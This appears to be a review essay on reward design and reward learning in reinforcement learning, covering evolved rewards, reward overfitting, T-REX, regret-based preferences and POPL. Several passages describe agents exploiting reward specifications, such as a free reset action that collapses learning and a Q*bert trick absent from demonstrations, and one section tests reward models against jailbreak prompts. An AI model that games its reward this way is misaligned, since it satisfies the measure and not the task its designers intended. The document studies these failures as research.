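Booth and colleagues did not test any evolved rewards. But one can build an argument from their results that a search like Niekum's is open to the same faults:

1. The search scores every candidate with one learner, and the ranking of reward functions can change a great deal with the learner.
2. It scores candidates in a sample of environments, and a reward function can be valid in some environments and invalid in others.
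3. It selects for the task metric, so an error in the metric carries over to the reward.
4. The winning reward function may therefore fail with another learner, in another environment, or by the standard that the designer really had in mind.

How much it matters that a reward fits only one learner depends on what the reward is for. Singh and colleagues deliberately included the agent in their definition of the best reward function. If the same Q-learner keeps using the evolved reward, D is the same as D₁ and there is nothing to overfit. The problem arises when someone changes the algorithm or publishes the reward for others to use.

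Niekum's search was better protected against overfitting to particular environments than most participants were, because it drew on all 12 placements of food and water, while they saw only a few in an hour. Training and scoring agents also exposes the mistake of ranking states by how good they are, because an agent that learns to drink for ever eats nothing and gets a low score. But an average score can hide failure on some placements. In the calculation above, a good agent is sated on about 53 per cent of steps when the food is 3 steps away and 23 per cent when it is 9 away. A reward function that fails on the distant placement therefore loses relatively little, and a small improvement on the easier ones can make up for it.

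The obvious response is to test in more varied environments. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues proposed evaluating learners on many environments drawn from a distribution, as a general remedy for what they called environment overfitting. By the same reasoning, a search could score each reward function with several learning algorithms and learning rates. This multiplies the computation needed to evaluate each candidate, and it covers only the kinds of variation that someone thought to include.

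Another reply is to optimise the learner and the reward together. Booth and colleagues note that automated methods usually find a reward function first and then tune everything else around it, which may be worse than joint optimisation. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) optimised both by adding reward-shaping parameters to an existing system for tuning the settings of PPO and another algorithm, SAC. In a simulated moon-landing task, the best reward depended on the settings in complex ways. Joint optimisation ensures that the reward suits the learner that will use it, but it doesn't make the reward more portable and might make it less so.

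Booth and colleagues recommend using two reward functions. One defines the task and stays fixed so that researchers can compare algorithms fairly. The other is a setting of the learner, like its learning rate, and can be changed along with the learner. A search for alternate rewards already has this structure, with the task metric as the fixed measure and the evolved function as the learner's setting. Separating the two makes overfitting easier to detect, because an overfitted reward lowers the agent's score on the fixed measure, but it doesn't help if the fixed measure is itself wrong.

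The task metric in Hungry-Thirsty is simple and given in advance, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that writing one is often hard in itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers a check that needs neither a metric nor a training run. A person ranks some example behaviours, and a score between −1 and 1 measures how closely the reward function's totals reproduce that order. In a Hungry-Thirsty study, 11 practitioners picked a reward function that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often when they had access to this score. The same check could be run on the reward function chosen by an automated search. It would catch P23's reward as long as the examples included both a long trip for food and an agent that stays at the water.

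### A searched reward in new conditions

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by search on a task the search had not used and against an exploit it had never included. Metoyer cites the 2010 article for the kinds of problem where reward search should help, but used CMA-ES instead of genetic programming, searching for 12 numbers in a reward whose form was fixed. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and, after each generation, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them.

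The reward gives the agent four needs, each a level between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Four events reduce them: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. The drive is the weighted sum of the squared levels. At each step the agent receives the task reward plus the amount by which the drive fell. The 12 numbers are a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need.

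The CMA-ES search tested 120 candidate rewards by training PPO agents on two grid-world puzzles with keys and doors. Metoyer then used the selected reward on a third puzzle, where the key is in a side room. The measure was the average success rate over all of training (the area under the learning curve).

| Reward used on the held-out puzzle | Average area |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 |
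| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 |
| Best of 120 random candidates | 0.298 |
| Reward found by CMA-ES | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed reward with events specific to this puzzle | 0.768 |

The searched reward clearly transferred to a puzzle that was not used to select it, although only 4 of 20 agents fully solved that puzzle, compared with all 20 using the hand-designed reward. The evidence for CMA-ES as a search method is weaker. On the two training puzzles, its reward did not reliably beat the best random reward, and its three finalists all scored lower when Metoyer retested them with new random seeds.

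Metoyer next retrained agents on one of the original puzzles with an extra action that carries no penalty and sets all four needs to zero. The average area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents had reached with the task reward alone. Metoyer had predicted a collapse before running the test. Because the agent is rewarded for reducing the drive, these rewards cannot total more than the starting drive of 0.64 over an episode, and the agent can earn all of that by using the reset once on the first step.

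Strictly, the selected reward is still a valid specification of the task, because an agent could do close to its best by pressing the reset once, taking the 0.64 and then solving the puzzle for the task reward as well. The agents failed to learn this. In the selected reward, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening never refill, so after a reset those events give no reward for the rest of the episode. The agent loses the signal that would have led it to the key and the door, which probably explains much of the collapse. Late in training, the agents were still pressing the reset on about 8 per cent of steps and choosing their actions almost at random.

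It is closer to reward overfitting, with the new action treated as a change of environment. Whether it meets the formal definition depends on how common such an action is in the wider distribution of environments. The searched reward does worse on average than the task reward alone only if more than about 78 per cent of environments contain a free reset. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection. This would let a search reject rewards that are vulnerable to those exploits, but it would not protect against unforeseen ones.

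## From searching for rewards to learning them from people

Niekum's 2010 search could score any candidate reward function because it was given a standard of success that a program could measure, the number of steps on which the agent was sated. For many tasks, nobody can write a program to measure success. A person may recognise considerate driving, for example, without being able to say how to measure it. In reward learning, the standard of success is unknown, so an algorithm infers the reward function from evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations, rankings or preferences between two examples.

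### Portable skills and robot demonstrations

Niekum came to reward learning through two other topics. In 2010, Niekum hoped that evolved rewards would help an agent find reusable skills. The following year, Niekum and Barto's *Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixture Models for Portable Skill Discovery* looked for such skills without evolving rewards. The agent had to visit three coloured lights in an order that changed from task to task. A hand-written rule marked each moment when the agent activated a light. The algorithm collected 10,000 of these moments, recorded the agent's distance from each colour, and grouped similar moments. Each group became the goal of one skill, such as going to the green light, and the agent could reuse these skills in any order.

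Niekum's doctoral thesis, *Semantically Grounded Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations* (2013), turned to robots that learn by being shown a task. It argued that the limited time and skill of expert programmers often hold robots back more than hardware does. People guided a PR2 robot's arms through tasks such as assembling a table. Software then split the recordings into recurring segments, and the robot learned to replay these movements in new layouts rather than learning a reward function.

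### Rewards inferred from ranked demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is nearly the best possible. If the demonstrator performs poorly, an agent that learns from this reward will too. A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, a group that included Niekum, used rankings to avoid both problems. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network r̂ to give a higher total reward to better demonstrations. If demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, the network's probability for that order is:

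P(j above i) = exp(Σⱼ r̂) / [exp(Σᵢ r̂) + exp(Σⱼ r̂)]

Here Σᵢ r̂ and Σⱼ r̂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two demonstrations. Training uses many pairs of short excerpts and adjusts the network to make the observed rankings more probable. A reward of zero everywhere gives every ranking a probability of one half, so training moves away from it. If the network learns what makes one poor demonstration better than another, an agent trained on its reward may outperform the best demonstration.

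Scoring a reward function this way requires no reinforcement learning, whereas each score in the 2010 search required running a learning agent for its whole lifetime.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. The final agent beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. The largest gain, from 800 to about 32,346 points in Q*bert, is weak evidence that the network had learned the game's goal, because its reward predicted scores poorly in that game and the agent had found a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration.

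In these tests the rankings came from the true game scores rather than from a person. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations instead, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

### Two ways to judge a piece of behaviour

The T-REX formula assumes that people compare pieces of behaviour by their total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), which Niekum also co-wrote, examines what happens if people judge by something else.

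A segment σ is a short stretch of behaviour that passes through states s₀ to sₙ. Its partial return is the sum of its rewards:

partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

The alternative depends on how good each decision was. Let V*(s) be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s, and Q*(s, a) the highest obtainable if the agent takes action a first. The optimal advantage of an action is the difference:

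A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Regret adds up these losses:

regret(σ) = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + … + A*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)]

If actions have certain outcomes, this equals V*(s₀) − [partial return(σ) + V*(sₙ)].

Suppose that every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts 10 steps from its goal, so V* at the start is −10. One segment goes two steps towards the goal and the other goes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2. The first ends where V* is −8, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The second ends where V* is −12, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With the same logistic formula as in T-REX, a person who judges by partial return would choose each segment half the time, while one who judges by regret would choose the first about 98 per cent of the time. In earlier work, Knox, Niekum and others found that the regret model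 fitted real human preferences better.

### When an advantage function serves as a reward

Most algorithms that learn from preferences assume that people judge by partial return. They fit a function g whose sum over a segment's steps predicts people's choices, then use g as the reward. If people instead judge by regret, the function that fits their choices is the advantage function A*, and the agent receives that as its reward.

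Knox and colleagues prove that using an exact A* as the reward function leaves the optimal actions unchanged. No action earns more than zero, and every state has an action that earns exactly zero, so the highest possible total from any state is zero. The agent can therefore behave optimally by taking an action with the highest immediate reward, which is also a best action for the task.

This is also a case of potential-based shaping. If the potential is Φ = V*, the shaped reward for a step is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). On average, this equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), or A*. The agent no longer has to work out delayed consequences, because the immediate reward already includes them. Shaping adds only the change in value, so going round a loop earns nothing extra. This avoids the problem in Dabney and Barto's experiment, where the reward was the optimal value itself.

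A reward found by search also speeds up learning, but it carries different information from A*. The best brute-force reward for Hungry-Thirsty uses the same four numbers wherever the food and water are, so the agent has to learn the route, which A* already contains. If the water moves, A* keeps rewarding steps towards the old corner, while the searched reward still favours drinking. But A* is guaranteed to keep the task's best behaviour unchanged in the environment it came from, and a searched reward is not.

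Knox and colleagues tested learned advantage functions in 100 small grid worlds, with 100,000 simulated preferences generated from regret. A Q-learner learned faster from the approximate advantage function than from the true reward. Because the preferences were simulated, the experiment shows what would follow if people judged by regret but doesn't test whether they do.

### An undetermined constant

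A learned approximation of A* has a flaw that the exact function lacks. Preference data compare segments of equal length, so adding the same constant to g at every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the constant, but it matters when an agent can choose when an episode ends. If some loop of states has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever, much as P23's reward could keep an agent at the water. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it should continue.

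In 1,080 runs on 90 very small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using a learned function as a reward with using the same function as a direct guide to the best action. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which use would do better from the learned function's total over the best loop and whether the task's best policy ends the episode.

A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the end of an episode, where every reward is zero. This ties the constant to a known value, and it brought the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. A simpler option is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest learned advantage, because an added constant cannot change which action that is. Knox and colleagues favour this use if preferences do come from regret.

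They apply the same interpretation to language models fine-tuned on human preferences. The usual method treats each reply as a separate problem, ignoring its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, but it makes sense if the function is an advantage, which already accounts for later consequences.

### People who want different things

All of these methods produce a single reward function, although the people who supply the preferences may disagree. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which reunited Niekum with Spector, proposed learning a set of reward functions instead. Hidden context is anything that affects a person's preferences but the algorithm cannot observe. For example, left-handed and right-handed people may want a robot to pass them objects on different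 sides. The method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), aims to find a good reward function or policy for each group without knowing who belongs to which.

POPL chooses among candidates by lexicase selection, a technique from Spector's work on genetic programming. It goes through the preferences one at a time in random order and keeps only the candidates that rank the current pair correctly. If none of the remaining candidates does so, it skips that preference. It stops when one candidate is left. If several remain after the last preference, it picks one of them at random.

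In an invented example, people compare clips of a robot arm doing a job. Candidate reward function A penalises each second, B each jolt, and C both equally.

| Preference | Preferred clip | Other clip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds, 6 jolts | 4 seconds, 1 jolt | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 9 seconds, 1 jolt | 4 seconds, 3 jolts | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 2 seconds, 4 jolts | 6 seconds, 2 jolts | Pass | Fail | Pass |

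A wins if preference 1 comes first, because only A passes it, and B wins if preference 2 comes first. In the order 3, 2, 1, preference 3 leaves A and C. Both fail preference 2, so the algorithm skips it, and preference 1 then eliminates C. Over the six possible orders, A wins four times, B twice and C never.

Selecting for the most passes would always choose A. Lexicase selection also keeps B, because B satisfies someone whom A does not. The compromise, C, passes as many preferences as B but never wins, because A passes every preference that C does. A compromise can win only if it passes a combination of preferences that no specialist passes in full.

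POPL starts from a population of random candidates. It repeats the selection, with a new random order each time, until it has filled a new population. A successful candidate may appear many times in this new population. POPL then adds Gaussian noise (small random numbers from a bell curve) to every candidate's parameters and repeats the selection process. In the larger experiments, the candidates differed only in the last layer of an existing neural network.

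### The theorem and its assumption

A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same preferences and at least one more. In the table, A and B are Pareto-optimal and C is not. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state a theorem that, in a "completely noiseless setting", each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies, judged by everyone's preferences. They argue by contradiction. The group's best policy passes every preference that fits the group's values, so a policy that did at least as well on every preference would have to be the group's best policy instead.

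That step does not follow from a finite set of preferences. In the table, a reward function that assigned an arbitrary number to each of the six clips could pass all three preferences, and so would beat both A and B, without representing what anyone wants. Very flexible policies raise the same problem, so the result needs a limit on how flexible candidates can be. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider such a limit when they define contradictory preferences, but their theorem covers all possible policies.

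The noiseless assumption matters because people make mistakes. If someone clicks on the wrong clip, that answer will sometimes come first in the random order, and POPL will select candidates that agree with it. Lexicase selection also guarantees Pareto-optimality only relative to the current population. *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives* notes that lexicase selection was originally meant for criteria that rarely conflict, and that earlier studies of conflicting criteria had mixed results.

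### Results with two groups

In a simple test with two simulated groups, POPL recovered a suitable reward function for each, while B-REx, a method Niekum had helped to develop, did so for only one. In a grid world where the groups preferred different doors, POPL found policies for both doors, while a set of policies trained by gradient descent served only one group. POPL also did better than the policies trained by gradient descent on simulated robot tasks in which one group valued speed and the other safety.

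The largest test used preferences about a language model's answers. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the algorithms were given no labels showing which. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A lower rate in the middle column is better.

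| Reward model | Higher reward for harmful answer | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| B-REx, average reward | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| POPL, average reward | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious score | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical DPL, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL's cautious score for an answer is the 10th percentile of the rewards assigned by its set of reward functions, so an answer scores well only if nearly all of them give it a high reward. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of rewards for each answer, did slightly better than POPL on both measures when it used cautious scoring. But POPL can adapt an existing reward model in under an hour on one graphics processor, whereas DPL has to train a new one. The test covers the reward models' scores, not the behaviour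 of a language model trained on them.

### POPL and the 2010 search

Both methods evolve a population of candidates, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | Reward search, 2010 | POPL |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Push programs, through crossover and mutation | Network parameters, through Gaussian noise |
| What scores a candidate | The task metric, after an agent has learned from the reward | The human preferences it ranks correctly |
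| What the method keeps | The best reward function | A set of reward functions or policies |

POPL selects reward functions without training an agent, so the selected functions cannot be fitted to a particular learner's weaknesses. But this also means POPL does not test what an agent would do with them. A reward function could rank every pair correctly and still lead an agent to stay at the water if none of the pairs included that behaviour.

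Niekum has not said in any known talk, interview or paper up to 2026 that his early search led to his work on reward learning. In his thesis acknowledgements, he credits Spector, who "helped to jump-start my research during my first year", but doesn't mention reward learning. The invited talks he lists up to 2023 include several on human preferences and value alignment, but none has a title about reward search. His 2023 paper with Booth cites the 2010 article on the search, but in connection with reward design, not with learning rewards from people. Brown and colleagues and Knox and colleagues don't cite the article, and neither do Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, although they cite several papers on lexicase selection.
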